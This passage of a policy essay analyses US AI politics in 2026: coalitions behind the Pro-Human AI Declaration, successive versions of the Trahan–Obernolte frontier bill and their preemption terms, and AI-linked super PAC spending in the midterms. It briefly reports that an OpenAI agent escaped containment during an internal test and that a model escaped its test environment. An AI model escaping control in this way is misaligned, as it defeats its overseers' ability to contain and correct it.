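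The alliance that removed the moratorium could do little about any of this, because its strength was in blocking majorities in Congress. The order also told officials to draft a federal preemption law that would leave state child-safety laws alone, which would give the parents' groups in the alliance less reason to fight it. Opponents can easily break up an alliance of people with separate grievances by exempting one partner's laws at a time.

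### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration commits anyone to

In March 2026 a broad group of organisations tried to agree on what they supported. They drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles fall under five themes, which *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists as human control, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability.

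The signatories are more varied than those of any earlier AI statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 42 organisations on its website, including:

- **Unions:** the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation.
- **Religious groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.
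- **Family and parents' groups:** the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!
- **Safety groups:** the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI.
- **Consumer and democracy groups:** Public Citizen, Common Cause and Protect Democracy.

Bannon endorsed the text as an individual, and so did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

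Some of the principles are specific enough to write into law. One would deny legal personhood to AI systems, so a court could not treat a model as owning a company or being responsible for its own acts. Another would require a label telling people whether they are dealing with a bot. A third would make AI executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms, though legislators would have to decide which harms count. None of these would have required anyone to check how OpenAI contained its agents before the Hugging Face breach.

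Other phrases are so broad that signatories who would support different bills can each read their own demand into them. PauseAI could take the principle that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" to mean a ban on superintelligence. A union could take it to mean that a manager, rather than software, must decide whom to dismiss, and a teacher could apply it to marking essays.

The signatories can all support "avoiding concentration of power" until someone writes a bill, which could set them against each other. A progressive group might want Congress to break up the largest developers, while a conservative one might worry more about government surveillance. Some safety advocates would prefer a small number of closely supervised developers, which would leave more power with both the companies and the regulator.

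The declaration's sponsors also published a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control, the most popular principle of those tested. The wording suits both the public and the 42 organisations because they can endorse it without giving anything up. The same is true of saying yes to Gallup's question about whether AI should have rules at all.

A declaration can still be useful. People who have spent days drafting together know whom to call when a bill appears, and a Republican senator may listen to an evangelical leader who would ignore a safety researcher. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups on the left and right sent a letter in September asking Trump to release his confidential review framework. Unlike most of the declaration, this request was specific enough for the White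 House to grant or refuse. It was also easy for every group to sign, because a union or a church didn't have to drop any of its demands to support it.

A separate organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, now has staff and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The Future of Life Institute helped found it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that works on AI safety, is a member. One of the coalition's five projects is to coordinate policy across states, Congress and foreign governments. The others include designing alternative AI systems and testing messages. The coalition's public description of this work does not mention any bill that its members have agreed to support.

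### Bannon and Sanders on one programme

The Future of Life Institute announced a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September 2026, with Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the programme. The programme also included Blackburn, Greg Casar, union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

Such a line-up shows a Republican politician that he can criticise AI companies without looking like a Democrat, but it doesn't show him how to vote. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bannon attacked "the Oligarchs" for lying about the dangers but proposed no law. Casar wants to pause advanced AI development, while Blackburn has sponsored a bill to rein in the states, so they could applaud each other's speeches and still vote against each other's bills.

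Two other speakers were clearer about their priorities. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wants politicians to treat safety as equal in importance to innovation. She pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. Her union can win protections like these directly from companies, so it doesn't depend on a federal frontier law.

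Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, said that parents "don't trade lives" and would not give up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for a bad AI law. Her position is reasonable, and it suggests that a coalition seeking strong rules for frontier models would lose parents like her if it accepted weaker protection of children in return.

### The trade that Trahan and Obernolte offered

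In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, backed by three Democrats and three Republicans. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two lead sponsors argued that AI policy would only be "built to last if it's written by both parties".

The bargain was federal safety rules in return for preemption. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The federal centre that tests AI models would have received more money and a firmer legal basis. The industry would have got the three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

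According to Roll Call, Trahan's office expected California to lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI content. Congress would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with a national version that state attorneys general could still enforce. State laws on how people use or deploy AI would have survived.

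ARI had started running ads in Trahan's Massachusetts district earlier that week, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress did nothing, and that the draft would stop them from responding to new harms.

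Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more positive. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little in return, saying "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They expected companies to use the clause in court against laws that Congress had never meant to override.

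That last fear partly explains the disagreement between the two sides. Trahan's office thought it was easy to tell a law about developing a model from a law about using one. But suppose a state requires chatbots to steer suicidal teenagers toward help. A company could argue that it can comply only by retraining its model, so the state is regulating development. The company might lose, but only after the state had spent years in court.

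### Leicht's case for taking the offer

Anton Leicht liked the draft and thinks the safety groups handled it badly. In *The Flood*, he writes that ARI's advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and were full of claims linking preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks the groups had bet that the terms would keep improving as states passed more laws and voters paid more attention to AI, so they wanted to kill any early deal. He thinks they had also bet on the alliance that defeated the moratorium, which he considers ideal for delay but nearly impossible to redirect, because unions, child-safety groups and populists would never give up state laws for a narrow law on frontier safety.

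Leicht concedes that neither bet was unreasonable and that the draft was probably never going to pass. His main worry is that a member of Congress who cares about dangerous models, but disagrees with the usual advocates about copyright or economic regulation, may look at what happened to Trahan and decide to leave AI alone. He proposes a wider range of safety groups, some able to talk to free-market Republicans and others to the left, so that one group's refusal doesn't look like the whole field's.

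Nobody has counted the politicians who stayed away, so that effect is impossible to measure. But Trahan wasn't deterred, and she and Obernolte came back seven weeks later with a narrower bill.

### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take

The new bill had the same six sponsors, who gave different reasons for supporting it. Obernolte wanted clear rules that would keep the United States ahead (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the model that had escaped from its test environment that month. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

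Safety advocates would gain a good deal from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The heaviest duties fall on developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An independent assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would have to report on each of these companies at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois' auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework.

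The bill would also have covered the Hugging Face breach much better than California's SB 53 does. Developers would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The assessments would cover models used only internally, which matters here because OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test.

The strongest clause would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No state has enacted anything close to this power. A provisional suspension order would normally lapse after 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully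 could go to prison for up to ten years.

However, a Secretary who wanted fast development could choose not to use the power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the Secretary refused to act, officials could no longer use another law, such as export controls, for that purpose.

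Two details of the bill deserve close attention from safety advocates. The department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so the law would cover a smaller share of dangerous models as training them took less computing power. The bill also calls precautions "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expected a model to cure several diseases could approve a risk that most people would find appalling.

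States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The clause would replace most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted, and it no longer had a three-year limit. But it would cover much less than the June draft did. States could still protect children and consumers, enforce civil-rights law and set rules for their own use of AI. Laws on whistleblowers or liability for harm also seem to fall outside the three subjects, so a state could perhaps still pass part of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

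The July text would therefore require few concessions from most members of the old alliance. Parents would keep their chatbot laws, and unions would keep most state rules on employers' use of AI. The state laws it would displace were mainly the safety advocates' own, and they would get stronger federal laws in exchange. Leicht's claim that the alliance could never trade fits the June draft better than this bill. State legislators would still lose authority, though Fiefia, speaking to the panel Keith covered, said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

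### Turning the ceiling into a floor

Trahan changed the bargain again after the election. Her 19 November outline switched to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Politico's report, relayed by Lau and colleagues, she would also require more incident reports, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

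| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Those that specifically regulate AI development | Those that put new duties on developers in three subjects | Weaker laws in those subjects |
| Stricter state laws | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date | Survive |
| Sponsors | Three from each party | The same six | Trahan, so far without Obernolte |

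The federal minimum wage is a simple example of a floor. Congress sets it at $7.25 an hour, any state may require more, and it is easy to see which of two wages is higher. AI laws are harder to compare. If federal law required an audit every six months and a redacted public report, while a state required one audit a year and publication in full, the state's law would be weaker on timing but stronger on openness.

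Congress could tell courts to compare the laws clause by clause, but a company would then face two audits a year and have to publish the state audit in full. Or it could tell courts to compare each law as a whole, which would give judges wide discretion. Federal medical-privacy rules deal with the same problem by listing what makes a state law "more stringent". Trahan's bill would need a similar list to keep companies and attorneys general from arguing over every difference.

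A floor also takes away most of what preemption was supposed to give the companies, because a developer that sells in all fifty states would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Matt Schruers, the trade-group head, says he wants a harmonised national approach, which a floor doesn't provide. Even the July version may not have gone far enough for him. According to Broadband Breakfast, his group was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support, though this doesn't prove that it was opposed.

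Butler has suggested narrowing the gap by having Congress match the strongest protections that any state has passed. Few states would then have much reason to go further, and courts could settle the rare cases where a company can't obey both federal and state law. Companies would get something close to a single set of rules, though a demanding one. They might reasonably object that states may still pass stricter laws after the next accident.

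ARI and the other groups that fought the June draft have since seen the text improve, with each new version more favorable to state laws in at least one important respect. ARI can't take all the credit, because the breach and the election also strengthened Trahan's negotiating position. But the bill has lost the support of Obernolte, its most important Republican. If he stays away and nobody replaces him, the groups will have exchanged a weak bill for a stronger one that is still unlikely to pass.

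Waiting also helps safety advocates because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Each new state law makes a national standard more valuable to companies, so they should be willing to accept stricter federal rules to get one. This works only if safety advocates are eventually willing to accept federal preemption of state laws in return, since companies have no reason to improve an offer to a group that will refuse every version of it.

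### Counting votes for 2027

In its first weeks, the FRONTIER Act got no further than referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In that Congress, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
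|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These are minimum figures. If three Democratic senators opposed a bill, it would need seven Republicans to end a filibuster and fourteen to override a veto. An override is harder in the Senate than in the House, because it requires a quarter of Senate Republicans (11 of 44) but less than a fifth of House Republicans (31).

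A Democratic alliance could therefore pass almost any bill in the House, but it could not enact one. It could use a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but such a bill can cover only spending and taxes, and Trump could still veto it. Democrats can reliably block a preemption law, because it cannot pass either chamber without their votes. Safety advocates who want only to protect state laws from Congress are therefore in a strong position for the next two years.

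Advocates of a federal law can either find eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives willing to defy a Republican president, or find four Republican senators and persuade Trump to sign. His signature would reduce the Republican votes needed by seven in the Senate and 31 in the House, so persuading him deserves a large share of advocates' attention, even if he looks unlikely to agree.

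Trump sometimes signs bipartisan deals. On 3 December 2026 he signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and other infrastructure projects and makes it harder for opponents to block them in court. In return, new data centres must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need, or build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that he thanked two Democratic senators by name, while another Democrat called the law a major rollback of environmental protection. The law shows that a deal is possible when each side gets something it can describe to its own voters.

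That law also gave away a concession that advocates might have traded. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had hoped to make data centre construction conditional on federal review of AI models. Congress has now given the industry faster permits in return for protection against higher electricity bills, with no safety condition. Preemption is the most valuable remaining concession that the industry and the White House want and Democrats can withhold.

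The three chip bills offer another model. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs all of them, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed a similar measure the year before. The two agree on exact rules for selling chips to China and on very little else. That agreement is more useful for passing a bill than Sanders and Bannon's shared dislike of billionaires. Eastland reports that the texts changed very little before Tim Scott approved their inclusion in the defence package. Steinhauser, speaking to Marketplace before that news, put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65 per cent and expected Trump to get some concessions in return.

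A broad AI law has no clear path through Congress yet. On 1 December Fiefia said he wasn't confident that Congress could pass one within a year, and Butler didn't expect one to be signed by then. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. The most useful new place to look for Republican votes may be the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, since one of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The caucus has more than two dozen members, but joining it doesn't commit them to supporting any bill.

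### Testing a partner before the bill arrives

Before relying on a partner, safety advocates should find out which specific clause that partner wants in a law. "Protect children" is too vague to bargain over, but a sponsor can write "keep state laws on chatbots for minors" into a bill, as the FRONTIER Act already does. A partner that can't name a clause may still be valuable at a rally or in opposing a bad bill, but a sponsor has no provision to offer in return for its support.

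Advocates also need to know what a partner would veto. Garcia has said this publicly, and Obernolte may be signaling his own objections by withholding his name from Trahan's rewrite. Advocates should be equally frank about what they would reject. If ARI would reject any preemption, Obernolte should know before he spends months drafting. The state legislators who signed the June letter should also know if ARI would accept preemption in return for emergency orders and licensed assessors.

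The hardest question is what happens when the partners' priorities conflict. Suppose Republican senators offer to pass the emergency orders if Congress also overrides state laws that protect children who use chatbots. Safety advocates would get the most powerful law they have ever been offered, but parents would lose protections they fought for. The advocates would probably never have the parents' help again if they accepted, but by refusing they may be giving up a power to stop a catastrophe to keep laws that do little to prevent one.

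Partners can decide in advance which bills each may support, though any choice will involve some sacrifice. Each might promise not to support a bill that overrides the other's laws, but remain free to support one that does nothing for the other. Parents could then back a children's bill that does not cover frontier models, and safety advocates could back the July version of the FRONTIER Act, without breaking the promise.

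Coalition partners can also put AI safety and child protection into one bill, as Fiefia did in Utah. His proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan for their models, and a child-protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. Legislators could not have voted against one requirement without voting against the other. The risk is that a committee chair offers to pass only the child-protection half, so the partners need to agree beforehand whether they would accept that.

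## Spending money in elections

A coalition needs legislators who will vote for its bill. Donors can help elect sympathetic legislators or frighten others into avoiding a subject. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks each spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress. Both were funded largely by people and companies that profit from AI.

### The model borrowed from crypto

Cryptocurrency companies developed the method in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake. The industry spent more than $130 million on that year's elections, according to the researcher Molly White's post *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. Fairshake spent more than $40 million opposing Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his seat after 18 years in the Senate. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the campaign as a message to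 other politicians not to cross the crypto lobby.

Such a message can be good value. Suppose a $10 million campaign defeats one critic, and 50 other legislators each drop a bill the industry dislikes because they don't want to be next. The industry has paid $200,000 for each bill it no longer has to fight. But this only works if politicians believe the money caused the defeat, and if defying the industry would win them few votes.

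White thinks election spending worked for crypto, because politicians later proposed or passed bills that the industry had drafted. AI is harder to defend this way. Weigel pointed out in 2025 that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas popular anger at the AI industry was growing faster than either party had expected.

The method has since become less reliable for crypto too. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the March 2026 Illinois Senate primary, but she won, according to the Associated Press's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). In November, Brown won back a Senate seat although the industry had spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

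### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to do for AI what Fairshake had done for crypto. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, has also been a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded a Republican consulting firm whose former staff worked on the crypto campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

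Leading the Future has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The main committee passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, campaigns for preemption. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

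Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded the rival network, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network supports stronger AI safeguards. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Scripps News reports that it has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. It funds Jobs and Democracy PAC to support Democrats, Defending Our Values to support Republicans, and a smaller bipartisan committee.

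*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic's $40 million pays for staff, research and lobbying, the recipient can spend other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

Guardrails Alliance is smaller and newer. Shaunna Thomas launched it in June 2026 to counter groups like Leading the Future, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

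Voters who saw these groups' advertisements often could not tell that the spending was connected to AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees ran similar advertisements in Texas, with one committee supporting a Republican and the other a Democrat. None of these four advertisements mentions AI. Candidates who win with this help know who paid for it, but voters have given them no mandate on AI.

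### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores was an obvious first target. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for an open, safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. His programme included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. In April he proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies to pay people who lost work.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and soon began advertising against Bores. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the network called this the "opening phase" of its midterm effort. The ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Palantir's chief executive and one of its co-founders are among Leading the Future's backers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates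 Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

| Committee | Who is behind it | Spending on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | More than $8.1m against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | More than $13m for Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive | $3.3m for Bores |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5m for Bores |
| Guardrails Alliance | Shaunna Thomas's group | At least $285,000 for Bores |

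Reports differ on whether Public First spent $13 million or $15 million, and federal records support the lower figure. Sledge found in Federal Election Commission filings that the two main networks spent a combined $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent against him leaves about $13.2 million, which matches Transformer's figure. NDTV Profit's $15 million figure may include costs that Public First didn't report as spending on this race.

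Either way, AI safety groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Micah Lasher, Bores's main opponent. With Think Big's $8.1 million, that brought the outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million on Bores's, so Bores did not lose for lack of money.

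Lasher won on 23 June. With most of the votes counted, he had 39 per cent and Bores had 35. Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten the author of a state AI law, but it issued only a generic statement about its priorities. Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them. He had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted a national moratorium on building data centres.

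The simplest explanation is that Lasher was always likely to win. He was endorsed by Governor Kathy Hochul and by the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, who had been his mentor. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave Lasher a 61 per cent chance and Bores 10 per cent.

Others think the attack helped Bores by making him nationally known. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The odds fit this account. On the eve of the vote they stood at 68 per cent for Lasher and 31 for Bores. Counting only these two candidates, Bores's chance had risen from about 14 to 31 per cent. But over the same period his supporters spent their $19 million and he was campaigning, so the rise can't be credited to the attack alone.

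It is also possible that Bores lost because of $8 million of hostile advertising. Some polls in May showed him ahead, and a shift of just over 2 per cent of the electorate from Lasher to him would have changed the result. Nobody can rule this out, because no comparable district had the same candidates without the advertisements.

The safety groups' own spending may have come too late to do much. *Recent expenditures*, a page of White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, lists about $4 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC between 12 and 18 June, though several entries are identical and may be duplicates. Think Big reported only about $71,000 in the same week. By then voters had been hearing about Bores for months and were unlikely to learn much from a newspaper advertisement.

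The race is therefore poor evidence for a Fairshake-style threat. A politician could see that a critic of the industry lost, but also that the critic started far behind, attracted $19 million and came within four points of the winner.

### The November results

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (about 59 per cent). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (about 85 per cent), according to NDTV Profit, which counted when two of those races were still undecided.

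The spending totals are hard to compare directly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that White's tracker counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures add up to $117 million, but they may include overheads, gifts to other committees and state races. A count of congressional seats would leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

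The win rates are even weaker evidence of influence. If group A backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight in even races, and its money has no effect, it can expect 40 + 4 = 44 wins out of 48, or 92 per cent. If group B backs 17 candidates, all in even races, and raises each one's chance from 50 to 60 per cent, it can expect about 10 wins, or 60 per cent. Group B's money has gained an expected 17 × 0.1 = 1.7 seats and group A's none, even though A has a much higher win rate.

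Even B's record would not prove that its money worked. In 17 evenly matched races, a group would win ten or more by chance about 31 per cent of the time. Public First's races weren't all evenly matched, and its 10 wins out of 17 could reflect a small effect from its spending, no effect, or a strong year for Democrats. A better measure would compare each candidate's result with an independent forecast made before the spending began, though it couldn't separate the effect of the spending from that of other changes during the campaign.

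Leading the Future's record resembles group A's. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its larger bets on close races went badly. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. A swing against Republicans over prices and the war with Iran would explain these defeats even if AI had no effect on voters. Most Republicans whom Public First backed in close races also lost.

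The network could have spent more, as it ended the cycle with just over $20 million left. Critics told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI, and had kept away from contested races for that reason. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead says that money does more in a primary, where many voters don't yet know the candidates. It spent $27.38 million on primaries. The two explanations are compatible, since a group can prefer primaries and also find that its name has become a liability by November.

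Public First can point to two winners who have worked on AI regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act, will both enter the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Wiener and Rutinel would matter to safety advocates even if the money made no difference to their elections, because few members of Congress have ever drafted an AI law.

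### Donors who left and candidates who changed sides

Some of Leading the Future's donors decided against giving more. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

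Employees have unusual power over a frontier developer because rivals are always trying to hire them. This gives safety advocates a cheap way to weaken the other side, since persuading one donor to keep $25 million deprives it of more money than Leading the Future spent on Bores, Graham and the Florida governor's race combined. But this depends on the donor being named, because staff can't object to a gift they never hear about.

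Some of the candidates the network backed have also been less loyal than it may have expected. Donalds won in Florida but supports state AI regulation, which the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the "MAGA" advertisement and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, now wants "federal guardrails" and says that AI "could also destroy our kids". But Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, has stayed closer to the network's view and stresses innovation in federal law.

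A super PAC has little power over a candidate once the election is over. The law bars it from coordinating with the campaign, so it can't make an agreement about how the candidate will vote in office. It can only threaten to withhold money or oppose the candidate next time, and that threat is weak when most voters favour regulation. Alternatively, McAdams may have believed in guardrails all along, in which case Leading the Future chose badly.

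### The objections to safety money

The most damaging criticism of Public First is that it depends on Anthropic, a company with a stake in the rules. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, still worries about regulatory capture by the top AI companies, according to *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues. Critics on the left can point to Illinois, where the Associated Press found that both AI networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology and higher taxes on the wealthy. They can also point to North Carolina, where a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to protect Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, from a progressive challenger.

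Bores's candidacy is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic funds Public First to get gentle rules. Public First spent more on him than on any other candidate it is known to have supported, and he wanted to tax AI use and shares in companies like Anthropic. A company seeking gentle rules would have been unwise to pay for that. But one candidate can't settle the question, and Public First Action's secrecy makes it harder to settle, because outsiders can't tell who gave the other $40 million or what those donors want. The group could answer much of the criticism by publishing its donors and the positions a candidate must hold to get its support.

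Spending by safety groups also attracts opposing spending. Leicht argues that when two networks compete to look powerful, one side's endorsement gives the other a reason to attack, and the attacker can often cancel out a large effort with a much smaller one. Donors then pay more for advertising without gaining anything. In New York, however, Leading the Future attacked first. Transformer attributes much of the support for Bores to the backlash, so the safety groups were the ones responding. Their defenders say that leaving Bores undefended would have been worse, because it might have given Leading the Future the reputation Fairshake earned by beating Brown.

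Election spending also adds to Leicht's worry that politicians will avoid AI. He reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates now refuse to discuss it. If politicians do avoid the subject, both networks could lose, but the industry would lose less because Congress would pass no safety law. The November campaign suggests that not all politicians were afraid to discuss AI. Dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to technology companies, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke about human extinction in his victory speech. Many of these Democrats talked mainly about data centres, though, so members of Congress could still be avoiding the narrower and less popular subject of frontier models.

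Guardrails Alliance has responded to the industry's threats with threats of its own. It spent more than $1 million campaigning against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, American Mission's candidate in Montana, and both lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts the figure at more than $1 million against each. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that in October a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. Fairshake uses the same method for the opposite purpose. The method may work better for the side that voters already agree with, but it could also add to the silence that Leicht describes, because a nervous candidate can avoid provoking either side by saying nothing.

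### Many small channels

Leicht wants donors to spread election money across the wider range of safety groups he proposed after the fight over Trahan's draft. He expects employees of frontier developers to become rich as their companies go public, and to find only a handful of organisations able to spend their donations well. He wants the new groups to exist before the money arrives. If the groups really disagreed with one another, opponents would struggle to attack them all as one conspiracy.

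Supporters of concentration argue that politics is hard and that a united network can put everything into the races or bills that matter most. They expect Democrats to lead on regulation and think no Democrat can win a majority against unions, parents and public opinion. Leicht takes the argument seriously but thinks they overrate extra money. He argues that a modest sum can give a politician a message and a reason to keep using it, while millions more mostly buy advertisements in a contest where the other side is also advertising.

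The Bores race supports Leicht on that last point but also shows a weakness in his plan. Four separate committees, with donors ranging from a crypto executive to AI workers, all spent money on Bores in the same primary. Adding committees won't spread the money across more candidates if their donors all favor the same one. Leicht would have to answer that the new groups need different beliefs as well as different names, which is harder to arrange because the same few companies employ most of the prospective donors. Small groups can also hide who is paying, and a voter who sees several unfamiliar committees may think that support is broader than it is.

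### How influence would show

Leading the Future can succeed without changing the outcome of many races. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 41 winning candidates the network backed could therefore help to block or dilute a law, even if nearly all of them would have won without its support.

If a bill like the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote in the next Congress, researchers can compare members whom Leading the Future backed with members of the same party, from similar districts, who received nothing. They need to record each member's position before the money arrived and count the changes, because a super PAC picks candidates who already agree with it. Panetta, for example, may have stressed innovation for years. If ten of the backed members had supported state AI laws in 2025 and six of them vote to override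 those laws in 2027, while hardly any similar members switch, that would be strong evidence that the money influenced their votes.

Most bills never reach a vote, so sponsorship can reveal influence earlier than votes do. Donors might get a member to sponsor a preemption bill or withdraw sponsorship of a safety bill. The terms of a bill can also change before anyone votes. Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act shortly after Think Big began running advertisements against the bill's author. The timing suggests that the advertisements may have influenced her, but the report doesn't establish that they did, and she already had California's milder law to copy.

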